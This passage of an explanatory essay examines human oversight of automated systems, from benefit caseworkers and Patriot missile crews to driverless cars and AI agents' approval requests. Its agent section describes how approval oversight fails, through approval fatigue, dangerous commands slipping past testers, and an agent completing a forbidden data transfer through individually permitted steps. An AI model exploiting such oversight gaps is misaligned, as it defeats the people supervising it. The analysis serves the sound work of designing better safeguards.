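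The EDPS checklist also includes confidence signals, and there is now some direct evidence for a version of them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, with 72 AI-trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors, this time for all the doctors. One group also saw a notice of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light showing how far to trust the recommendation. The score and traffic light were based on the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

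The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit is probably real but could be small. The trial tested the notice and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped.

The signals may also help less in practice. Qazi and colleagues inserted the errors into one model's advice, so nothing made other models especially likely to repeat them. When errors arise naturally, several models might make the same one. Three models could all mistake the sister's deposits for wages and show a green light, which would give the caseworker less reason to look than no light at all. An office that wants to use such signals should first test them on its software's past mistakes.

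### A second reviewer

For decisions with legal effects, the EDPS recommends that more than one person check each case independently. Every refusal of housing benefit has legal effects, so the office would need another 600 hours a month and ten reviewers instead of five.

How much this helps depends on the rule for disagreements. At the earlier invented rates, each caseworker catches 40 percent of the 150 wrongful refusals and wrongly overturns 3 percent of the 2,850 correct ones, and we assume that their mistakes are unrelated. If either caseworker can block a refusal, together they catch 96 wrongful refusals where one would catch 60, but they also overturn about 168 correct ones, up from about 86. If both must object, they catch only 24 wrongful refusals. Sending disagreements to a third person avoids both extremes and gives that person about 240 files a month.

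These figures are optimistic, because caseworkers who read the same file tend to make the same mistakes. A second check could also make things worse if each caseworker expects the other to be careful. Given the time a second check takes, the office would do better to keep the selective second check suggested earlier and use the remaining hours to give the first reviewer enough time.

### When checking costs as much as doing the work

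So far the benefit office has used software for a narrow task with a short output. Language models can do much more, such as read a whole file and write an assessment of it. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) use the case of policing to argue that human review of such work is often incoherent.

Relins and Birks argue that a narrow tool and the police officer using it do different jobs. The tool gives a risk score with a known error rate, and the officer decides what the score means in light of everything else. A general-purpose model does the officer's own job of analysis. To find an error in its assessment, the officer must either already know the correct analysis, in which case the model isn't needed, or work it out, which is the task the model was supposed to take over. An organisation can therefore have the time savings or the careful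 review, but not both. Relins and Birks recommend that police forces pause operational use of these models until there is adequate evidence of how they behave in particular policing tasks.

The argument is strong for open-ended assessments, and it explains why an organization can promise "human review" at so little cost when its budget already includes the savings. But it assumes that checking an answer is about as hard as producing it, which is often untrue. Finding one letter in a 200-page file may take an hour, while checking the model's description of it takes a minute. The table gives examples from the invented office.

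| What the model reports | What the caseworker must do to check it | Cost compared with doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| "The monthly rent is £700, on page 3 of the lease" | Open page 3 | Very small |
| "A letter on page 140 shows that the sister lent the money" | Read the letter and match it to the deposits | Small |
| "Nothing in the file suggests a loan" | Read the whole file | About the same |
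| "The claimant's account is not credible" | Weigh all the evidence again | About the same, or more |

The difference between the second and third rows matters most. A caseworker can easily check what the model has found, but not whether it has missed anything. A model that searches the file for reasons to pay is therefore easy to supervise when it finds some, because each reason comes with a page number. It is hard to supervise when it finds none, and a refusal would rest on that result. Summaries have the same weakness, because every sentence in a summary can be accurate even if it leaves out the sister's letter.

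A computer can sometimes do the checking, but it may test the wrong thing. Relins and Birks cite an evaluation in which AI-written code that passed automated tests was often still unfit for use. Similarly, an automatic check that a refusal letter quotes the right income limit would not show whether the income was right.

How easily a reviewer can check an AI's output does not depend only on whether the AI is narrow or general-purpose. The office's income classifier is narrow, but a caseworker who wants to check its figure has to classify the deposits again. That takes a few minutes for three deposits and could take a morning for three hundred.

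Checking may be worth doing even when it takes as long as the original work. If a caseworker analyses the file independently and then compares the result with the model's, any disagreement is a useful warning. The office gains accuracy but saves no time, so it should plan for the full 600 hours or more and not promise that AI will reduce them.

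## Decisions too fast for a person

A caseworker can spend twelve minutes on a refusal because the claimant's situation barely changes in that time. A driver has only seconds to react when the car returns control in front of a stopped lorry, and extra staff or training will add few more.

The time budget for a decision is the time between the first usable warning and the last moment at which action can prevent harm. A person can hold the decision only if everything that has to happen fits inside it:

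noticing + understanding + choosing + acting + the system's response ≤ time budget

The time needed to intervene includes the system's response time, because a driver who brakes too late for the car to stop still hits the lorry. A warning is usable if it reaches someone who can recognise it and act on it. While an alert sits unread in an inbox, time passes without anyone having a chance to respond.

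### A car at 30 metres a second

Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) when it detects a stationary lorry 210 metres ahead and asks the driver to take over. At that speed it would reach the lorry in seven seconds, which is how long researchers often give drivers in experiments.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how quickly drivers respond. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after the alert or hazard appeared. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 82 metres in that time. If the driver then brakes hard, at an assumed 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 30² ÷ (2 × 7) = 64 metres to stop.

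| Driver | Takeover time | Distance before the driver acts | Distance to a standstill | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all studies | 2.72 s | 82 m | 146 m | 64 m |
| No handheld device | 2.54 s | 76 m | 140 m | 70 m |
| Handheld device | 3.61 s | 108 m | 173 m | 37 m |
| Slowest driver in one experiment | 6.7 s | 201 m | 265 m | None |

A driver holding a phone or tablet travels 32 metres further before acting than one who isn't. Experiments that tested both conditions in the same set-up found a larger gap of 1.33 seconds, or 40 metres. That is probably the better estimate, because other differences between studies can't explain it.

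The last row comes from an experiment listed in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), in which drivers took between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds to take over. The slowest driver would have started braking nine metres from the lorry and hit it at about 100 km/h. That experiment gave drivers ten seconds, and people take longer when they have more time, so this driver might have reacted faster with only seven. But a designer who plans for the average will still give slow drivers too little time, and they are the most likely to crash. The averages also leave out participants who never responded, and nearly all the studies took place in simulators.

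A driver can also respond quickly without understanding the situation, and some drivers in a hurry brake or swerve dangerously. Liang and colleagues therefore propose adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. In the studies they compared, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of six seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. To give that much warning at 30 metres a second, the car would have to detect the lorry about 260 metres away. Drivers may take much earlier warnings for false alarms.

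Designers can make takeovers safer, but only if the driver is awake. In a handful of studies, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to alerts they could hear or feel than to purely visual ones, which saves 42 metres at 30 metres a second. Slowing down helps more. At 15 metres a second, the same 210 metres gives the driver 14 seconds, and the car needs only 16 metres to stop. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and a ban on handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

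### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has a radar, computers that classify what the radar detects, and missile launchers. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

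On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system signalled for a friendly identification and got no reply. The crew fired and hit the Tornado, killing both airmen.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says the Patriot crew had "about one minute" to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The two accounts may measure from different starting points. Either would have been long enough to press a button, but the crew also had to discover that the symbol was wrong, and they had little to check it against.

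The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay with a nearby battery. They had not loaded the codes for one of the signals that coalition aircraft used to identify themselves. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that links between Patriot and other radars, including those on surveillance aircraft and warships, were so poor that a battery could be "very much alone".

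The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and gave little attention to recognising false alarms. The trade publication FlightGlobal reports that this crew was newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also too broad. It covered weapons from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fitted it. According to the Ministry of Defence, if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

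Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but the system engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile (an invented rate), it would report about four false attacks alongside the nine real ones. Even a low error rate can make an alarm unreliable when real attacks are rare.

After the Tornado's loss, some units put their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. In early April, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the missile's seeker looked for the non-existent target and found a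 US Navy F/A-18 instead. The missile killed the pilot, Nathan White.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a different account, in which an operator approved the system's recommendation without independently checking the information. The two accounts differ on whether anyone consciously chose to fire.

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them (18 percent) hit friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements (25 percent) because it includes a US F-16 that attacked a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to it. The lower figure better measures how often Patriot fired wrongly. Patriot also did well at its main job, intercepting missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and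 the incoming missiles caused no coalition deaths.

The Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also recommended repairing the identification system, improving the links between radars, and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. These additional measures matter because an operator with more control but no better information could still have fired at the Tornado.

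### Operators, the Army or the software

Investigators treated the two shootdowns differently. US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But a 2004 news report in the AI Incident Database says the military attributed the F/A-18's loss to operators at two batteries. An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the "ready" order, saying there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch.

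Hawley considers the reprimand unfair because the evidence looked clear only afterwards and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he describes how the Army rehearsed routines instead of teaching judgment, and moved people to new posts before they became expert. He had warned of such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper.

Ding mainly blames how the Pentagon buys software. Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, got most feedback from soldiers only when development was nearly complete and the basic design was hard to change. Testing had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody fixed the problem or taught operators about it. Ding doubts that more experience would have helped crews prevent many accidents, because they had so little time and information.

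The finding that a short wait would probably have saved the Tornado counts against this last point. A crew trained to expect false alarms might have held its fire. But the crew would have had to wait while an apparent missile flew towards them, and it's hard to blame them for not taking that risk when they had no reason to doubt the screen. The Army and the software's developers seem more at fault than the operators. It's hard to tell from the evidence how to divide the blame between the Army and the developers, because the Army accepted the design as well as writing the training.

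After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its specific permission before every launch. Getting permission often takes too long when a ballistic missile is approaching, but fortunately no more came. Later changes were more selective. A feature called "Weapon Safe" makes the system wait for an operator's explicit consent. According to Brookings, Army doctrine now allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode.

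It makes sense to have people decide whether to fire at slower targets, but the software still classifies which targets are slow. It labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, and the newer doctrine would still allow automatic fire at a target with that label.

### Letting the machine prevent the crash

If a person can't do their part in the time available, a designer can let the machine act alone to prevent harm. Some US fighter jets have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which compares the aircraft's position and projected path with a digital terrain map and pulls the aircraft up at the last instant before it would hit the ground. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 under strong acceleration and survived because the system took over.

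Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. The company helped develop the system, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a similar, older count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies an F-16 into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The 98 percent figure describes what the system should be able to do, and the published totals don't show how often it has pulled up unnecessarily.

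Automatic action is easy to justify here because almost no pilot wants to hit the ground and an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm. Air Combat Command explains that the designers required the system to activate only when a collision is otherwise unavoidable. The pilot can also override it. The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS also moved the aircraft automatically, but it could push a healthy aircraft towards the ground. Designers should therefore ask what a protective action does when there is no danger before they automate it.

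### Limits set in advance and the chance to veto

People can also approve a range of actions beforehand and let the machine choose within it. Some insulin pumps for type 1 diabetes use a glucose sensor to adjust the dose every few minutes. Patients and doctors choose the settings, but the pump has to make each adjustment without approval because patients need to sleep. Brown and colleagues reported a six-month trial of 168 patients in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. Among patients with an automated pump, the share of time that glucose was in the target range rose from 61 to 71 percent. It stayed at 59 percent in the comparison group, which had sensors and pumps without this automation.

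The pump treats one person and continually measures that person's response, so patients and doctors can see whether the settings are suitable. Patriot's criteria were also limits set in advance, but the people who set them had not adapted them to Iraq, and the crew had no reliable way to tell when the criteria were wrong.

With a veto window, the machine signals what it will do and waits a fixed time for an objection. Patriot's automatic mode works roughly this way, and operators can also abort a missile in flight. The veto failed in the F/A-18 case because nobody realised in time that the target didn't exist, so nobody stopped the missile.

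Giving a person time to object to a machine's action helps only if they can notice, understand, choose and act before the time runs out. Suppose operators have ten seconds to object but need fifteen to check a second radar. They will either let every action through or object without checking. Designers can time the check in a rehearsal. If most operators can't finish it, the designers should give them longer or make the machine wait for consent.

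### Slowing the process down

Financial markets sometimes halt trading to gain time. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. During the fall, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. According to a joint report by the two federal market regulators, selling pressure eased and prices then began to recover. Five seconds is too short for anyone to investigate a crash, so the pause probably helped by letting new buying orders arrive.

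Longer halts give people time to think. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent, as happened four times in March 2020. But halts can speed up a panic. In January 2016 China introduced rules that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 percent fall. The markets closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators suspended the rules. Traders may have rushed to sell because they expected trading to stop before they could get out.

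A market-wide halt also won't stop one firm's faulty software if the market as a whole looks normal. On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. When trading opened, old code on that server began sending orders without tracking which ones Knight had already filled. In about 45 minutes Knight made some four million trades and lost more than $460 million, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, or roughly $10 million a minute.

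Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error. Staff had time to act on them, but the firm hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Staff then tried to fix the problem while the system ran. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to send unwanted orders too. The regulator found that Knight did not have adequate controls to block orders that exceeded its financial limits, or adequate guidance for responding to such an incident. A hard limit on losses, set when nobody was under pressure, would have stopped the orders before anyone knew the cause.

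### A safe state and help from a distance

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so it needs a safe state in which to wait for a person. When a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote worker, such as whether a lane is closed. The car keeps control of the driving. If it can't continue, it stops or pulls over, which can give a person minutes to make a decision that would otherwise have to be made in seconds.

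*Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The analysis covers all the driving, so it doesn't show how much the fallback contributed.

Pulling over is normally sensible, but it isn't always safe. In October 2023 a self-driving car run by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres, because its software had misidentified the type of collision.

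Remote help also depends on having enough operators. When a power cut darkened many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, a surge of requests from Waymo's cars created a backlog, and some cars held up traffic while they waited. Even if an operator can answer one car in ten seconds, help may come too late for the fiftieth car in the queue. The company therefore has to plan for events in which many cars need help at once, not just for an average day.

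A car that stops on a freeway may itself be a hazard, like the lorry in the earlier example. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued on city streets. The cars' main mistake was going where they shouldn't have, so a better way of stopping would not have fully solved the problem. Barring them from freeways is a suitable response because a mistake there leaves the least time for help.

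### What people still decide

In all these systems, people make decisions before and after the emergency. They choose where and when the machine may run, what it may do there, what will stop it and who may restart it.

| System | Where and when it runs | Limits on its actions | What stops it | Who restarts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | The air force chooses which aircraft have it | It acts only to prevent an imminent crash | The pilot's override | The pilot resumes normal flying |
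| Patriot in automatic mode | Commanders choose the mode for the expected threat | Target criteria and rules of engagement | An operator, or launchers on standby | A commander who knows that "ready" may mean "fire" |
| Share trading | Exchanges set the hours and regulators approve the rules | Price limits, and each firm's limits on orders and losses | An automatic halt or the firm's own shutdown | The exchange, or a named executive if the firm's software failed |
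| Driverless cars | Regulators and the company choose the roads | Permitted speeds, weather and manoeuvres | A fault, a company pause or a regulator's order | The company, with the regulator's consent where it imposed the stop |

Restarting a system needs as much care as stopping it. The F/A-18 was shot down after what was in effect a restart, because the officer who ordered it didn't realise what the batteries would do next. Whoever restarts a system should know why it stopped, have evidence that the cause is gone, and know what the system will do in its first few seconds. Otherwise, it should stay off or restart in a mode that needs approval for each action.

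### Is this authority in name only?

The strongest reason to think so is that militaries have claimed human control on very little evidence. US air-defence systems have to operate under "positive human control", but according to Hawley, this can mean "not much more than having a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Raytheon has described Patriot as having a "man-in-the-loop (human) override", which gives a person a chance to intervene, although the phrase suggests that a person has to give approval.

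When software pulls up an F-16 whose pilot is unconscious, no person makes that particular decision, and an organisation shouldn't call this a human in the loop. But people can exercise real authority over a class of cases by setting rules in advance. A legislature that sets an income limit for housing benefit has made a decision about claimants its members never meet.

People who set a machine's limits in advance have real authority over it only if they understand the conditions in which it will run and have evidence of how it performs in them. They must also see the results and be able to change the limits or withdraw permission. Auto GCAS comes close to this standard, since its designers could test it against known terrain and pilots can report when it interferes. Patriot did not meet it in 2003, because its criteria suited a different mix of threats and the Army had failed to pass on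 what tests had shown about misclassification.

Permission given in advance should also expire when conditions change. Commanders might authorise automatic fire while they expect a missile attack, but require approval again when friendly aircraft are returning through the area. Requiring approval could slow the battery's response to a missile, so commanders have to weigh that danger against the danger of hitting their own aircraft. Making that comparison beforehand is an exercise of authority in a way that writing "the operator may intervene" in a manual is not.

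### Urgency that isn't there

The argument for acting in advance holds only when time is really short, and organisations can too easily claim that it is. Even in the Tornado case, the crew had been trained to engage early and probably had more time than they used. Brookings reports a proposal for "tactical patience", in which an uncrewed system waits for a better look at a possible threat, at greater risk to itself. That risk is much easier to accept for a machine than for a crew that may be under attack.

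In offices, people often confuse urgency with volume. The Cigna doctors had many claims to process, but that alone doesn't show that any patient would have suffered if a doctor had spent five minutes on each one. Hiring more staff can deal with volume, but it can't give a driver more time to react to a nearby lorry.

Anyone who says that a decision is too fast for a person should have to state the harm that waiting would cause, the last moment when action could prevent it, and how long people took to decide in a realistic test. If the harm is real but a reversible action can delay it, the machine can take that action and leave the rest of the decision to a person. For example, a bank's software might hold a suspicious card payment for a minute while the customer confirms it, without closing the account.

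Suppose a supplier tells the benefit office that its fraud software must stop payments automatically because fraud happens quickly. The software flags a claim on Monday, and the office is due to send the claimant's rent money on Friday. Four days is ample time for a twelve-minute review if the office has enough staff. An automatic hold would also harm the claimant by delaying the rent money.

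## Approving the actions of AI agents

The benefit office's staff can spend twelve minutes reviewing each claim because the software makes only one recommendation per claim. An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps by itself, usually by having a language model choose which tools to use, such as search, email or a payment system. Suppose the office has an agent that gathers documents, drafts letters and issues payments, and that it takes 30 actions on an average claim (an invented figure). At 10,000 claims a month, the agent would take 300,000 actions a month.

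Hardly any of these actions would look important to someone asked to approve them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people took a median of 16 seconds to answer an ordinary approval request. At that rate, the office's approvals would take 1,333 hours a month, which is full-time work for eleven people. Five people can review all the refusals.

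### Ordinary steps that add up to harm

Suppose a caseworker has accepted that the sister's money was a loan and approved the claim. The sister's bank statement is in the file as evidence. The agent mistakes her account number for the claimant's and updates the payment record with it. On Friday the agent pays the right amount, but the rent money goes to the sister. A person approving either step could have missed the error, because the update would have looked like a routine correction that staff could easily reverse, and the payment would have been for the correct amount.

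Hossain and colleagues study a similar problem, in which an action that looks acceptable completes something the user has forbidden. In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file and later asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

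In one study, 80 volunteers judged AI agents' requests, half of which were unsafe. They approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests when shown an ordinary prompt, and 32.5 percent when shown the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps. A screen that also stated the combined effect of those steps lowered the figure to 24 percent, but the difference from the log could be due to chance, so the clearest benefit came from showing people more of the history. This screen did no better than the log when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. Decisions took about 33 seconds with this screen, twice as long as with the ordinary prompt, so an office could use it only if it asked people for approval much less often.

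### How people answer approval requests

Programmers were early users of agents, so most of the data concern coding agents, which ask for approval before running certain commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous ones. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6 percent of these requests. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to requests because there are so many.

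An automated check blocked 89.0 percent of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6 percent.

Anthropic sells the agent, so it benefits when the agent can run longer without stopping. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. But developers would have to be more than six times as alert as the testers to match the automated check. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing individual approvals with that check as the default for many users. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

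*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read agents' requests carefully, 21 percent said they approve by default, and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. Some requests also give users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found this in 31 of 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, typically because the prompt showed a command but not its effect.

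Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. It took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 60 percent of those seven. Another group first set rules for four types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They received about 11 requests instead of 18, but their rules and decisions together blocked only 40 percent of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

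Some of those approvals were reasonable, since a traveller may be glad that an assistant has called the airport to confirm a flight. But the result gives an office reason to be cautious about relying on "ask" for anything it is unsure about, because "ask", unlike "never", only works when someone is paying attention.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent does more than tire people, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to pursue their own task while also judging plans, tool calls and explanations that arrive faster than anyone can read them. They also cite Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use.

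They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, approvals from tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next model would then be harder to supervise well, even if nobody intended this.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting loss of skill comes largely from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from users' own accounts. The fall in the testers' alertness supports their claim about fatigue, but it happened within single sessions.

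Usage data offer some support for the view that people can oversee agents without approving every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users do so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening, and it argues against laws that require approval of every action.

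People supervising an agent may be watching it, but the number of times they interrupt doesn't show whether they step in at the right moments. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Programmers can usually run code before they release it, whereas caseworkers can't test a refusal on a tenant before they issue it.

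Mitchell and colleagues' recommendations include letting people review related work in complete batches, setting in advance what the agent may do without approval, and requiring explicit checks before consequential steps. These measures make sense even if the long-term loss of skill turns out to be small.

### Frequent prompts or firm limits

A technical limit on what an agent can reach doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Coding agents often run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that controls which files and networks they can use. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox cut approval requests by 84 percent.

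OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adds an automated reviewer at the edge of the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Without the reviewer, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of the refused cases, so only three requests reached a person. These figures don't measure how many of the 713 approvals were right, and Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer does not guarantee security.

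| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it doesn't protect against |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every action | An action that is within the agent's powers but wrong in this case, if the person notices | Harm spread over several steps, and mistakes late in a long session |
| A technical limit | Any action outside the limit, however tired the staff are | A wrong action inside the limit, or a limit that someone has set badly |
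| An automated reviewer | Many dangerous actions, at any hour and in any number | The dangerous actions it fails to recognise, and facts missing from the records |

The benefit office should set limits first. If the agent can pay only the amount on an approved award, no one has to watch for a payment ten times too large. But a limit on amounts wouldn't have stopped the payment to the sister. People should focus on cases like that, where the agent is allowed to take the action and only the facts of the claim make it wrong. When too many routine actions need approval, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises organisations to fix the boundary first, which is better than training staff to approve the actions quickly.

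### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) combines these approaches in its official guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework tells organisations to limit an agent's powers before deciding where people should approve its actions. Its risk factors include whether the agent can change data or only read it, whether the agent can reach outside systems, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. IMDA prefers limits built into the system over written instructions, which an agent may not follow.

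People should approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, and suggests that people edit a complex plan rather than only accept or reject it. It also wants organisations to audit whether approvals remain effective.

One case study is Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle requests to its IT department. The agent handles 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. Dayos reports its savings on software licences but no error rate, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it works.

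A benefit office needs to apply two parts of the guidance with care. IMDA lists payments and sent communications as examples of irreversible actions that may need approval. An office that required approval for each one would have to approve 7,000 payments a month and every letter. IMDA also recommends blocking actions by default when no supervisor is available. That is sensible for deleting data, but a blocked payment can leave a tenant without rent money, so the office needs a deputy who can approve payments.

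### Sorting the agent's actions

To sort an agent's actions, the office can ask four questions about each type:

1. Can staff undo it before it does harm?
2. Does anything leave the office?
3. How much money or sensitive data could a mistake affect, including repeats of the same mistake?
4. What could later steps do with the result before anyone checks it?

The answers build on the factors used earlier to grade whole decisions, and the worst answer should again count most. An agent can read or draft without approval. It can also change internal records without approval if the changes are logged and staff can undo them before they cause harm. For many similar actions that go outside the office, a person can approve a single plan. Actions that are hard to reverse and depend on one claimant's circumstances need individual approval.

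| Agent's action | What matters most | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Read records and draft letters | Nothing changes or leaves the office, but the files are sensitive | Free, with access only to the claim it is working on |
| Label documents and add notes | Staff can restore the earlier version | Log and undo |
| Ask a claimant for a missing document | Staff can't recall the letter, but it tells the claimant little that is new | Approval of a plan covering the wording and who receives it |
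| Write to a landlord, employer or relative | The letter reveals that someone has claimed benefit | Approval of each letter |
| Pay approved awards | Money is hard to recover, and one error can affect many claims | Approval of the weekly payment plan, with fixed limits |
| Change the account that receives a claimant's money | Staff can reverse it, but only until the next payment | Approval of each change |
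| Send a refusal | A wrong refusal may lead to eviction | An official's decision on that claim, without which the software cannot send the letter |

The account change does not belong in the "log and undo" class because of the fourth question. Logging the change on Thursday protects nobody if the payment goes out on Friday and the next audit is in two weeks. The agent should not be able to do some things at all, such as delete original documents or raise its own payment limit.

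Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual prompts, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, though some of those users may have changed their minds. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites another system whose engineers approved 82 percent of plans. It also cites research in which reading a plausible plan increased misplaced trust, and points out that a list of steps doesn't show which ones rest on guesses.

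Besides the instruction to "pay 1,750 approved claims", the weekly payment plan should therefore show the official the total, the difference from last week, and every claim whose amount or account has changed, with the document that supports the change. The approval should cover only the payments in the plan, so the agent has to ask again before adding one or changing an amount. Terminal 3, another company in IMDA's case studies, uses a similar limit for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total transfer and specifies which records the agent may use, and the hardware blocks anything outside those terms.

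Suppose letters to third parties and account changes total 650 a month (again an invented figure). At three minutes each, approving them would take 32.5 hours a month, on top of the short weekly check of the payment plan and the time officials already spend deciding refusals. In three minutes, an official can open the bank statement and see that the name on it is the sister's.

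## Testing the oversight and changing who decides

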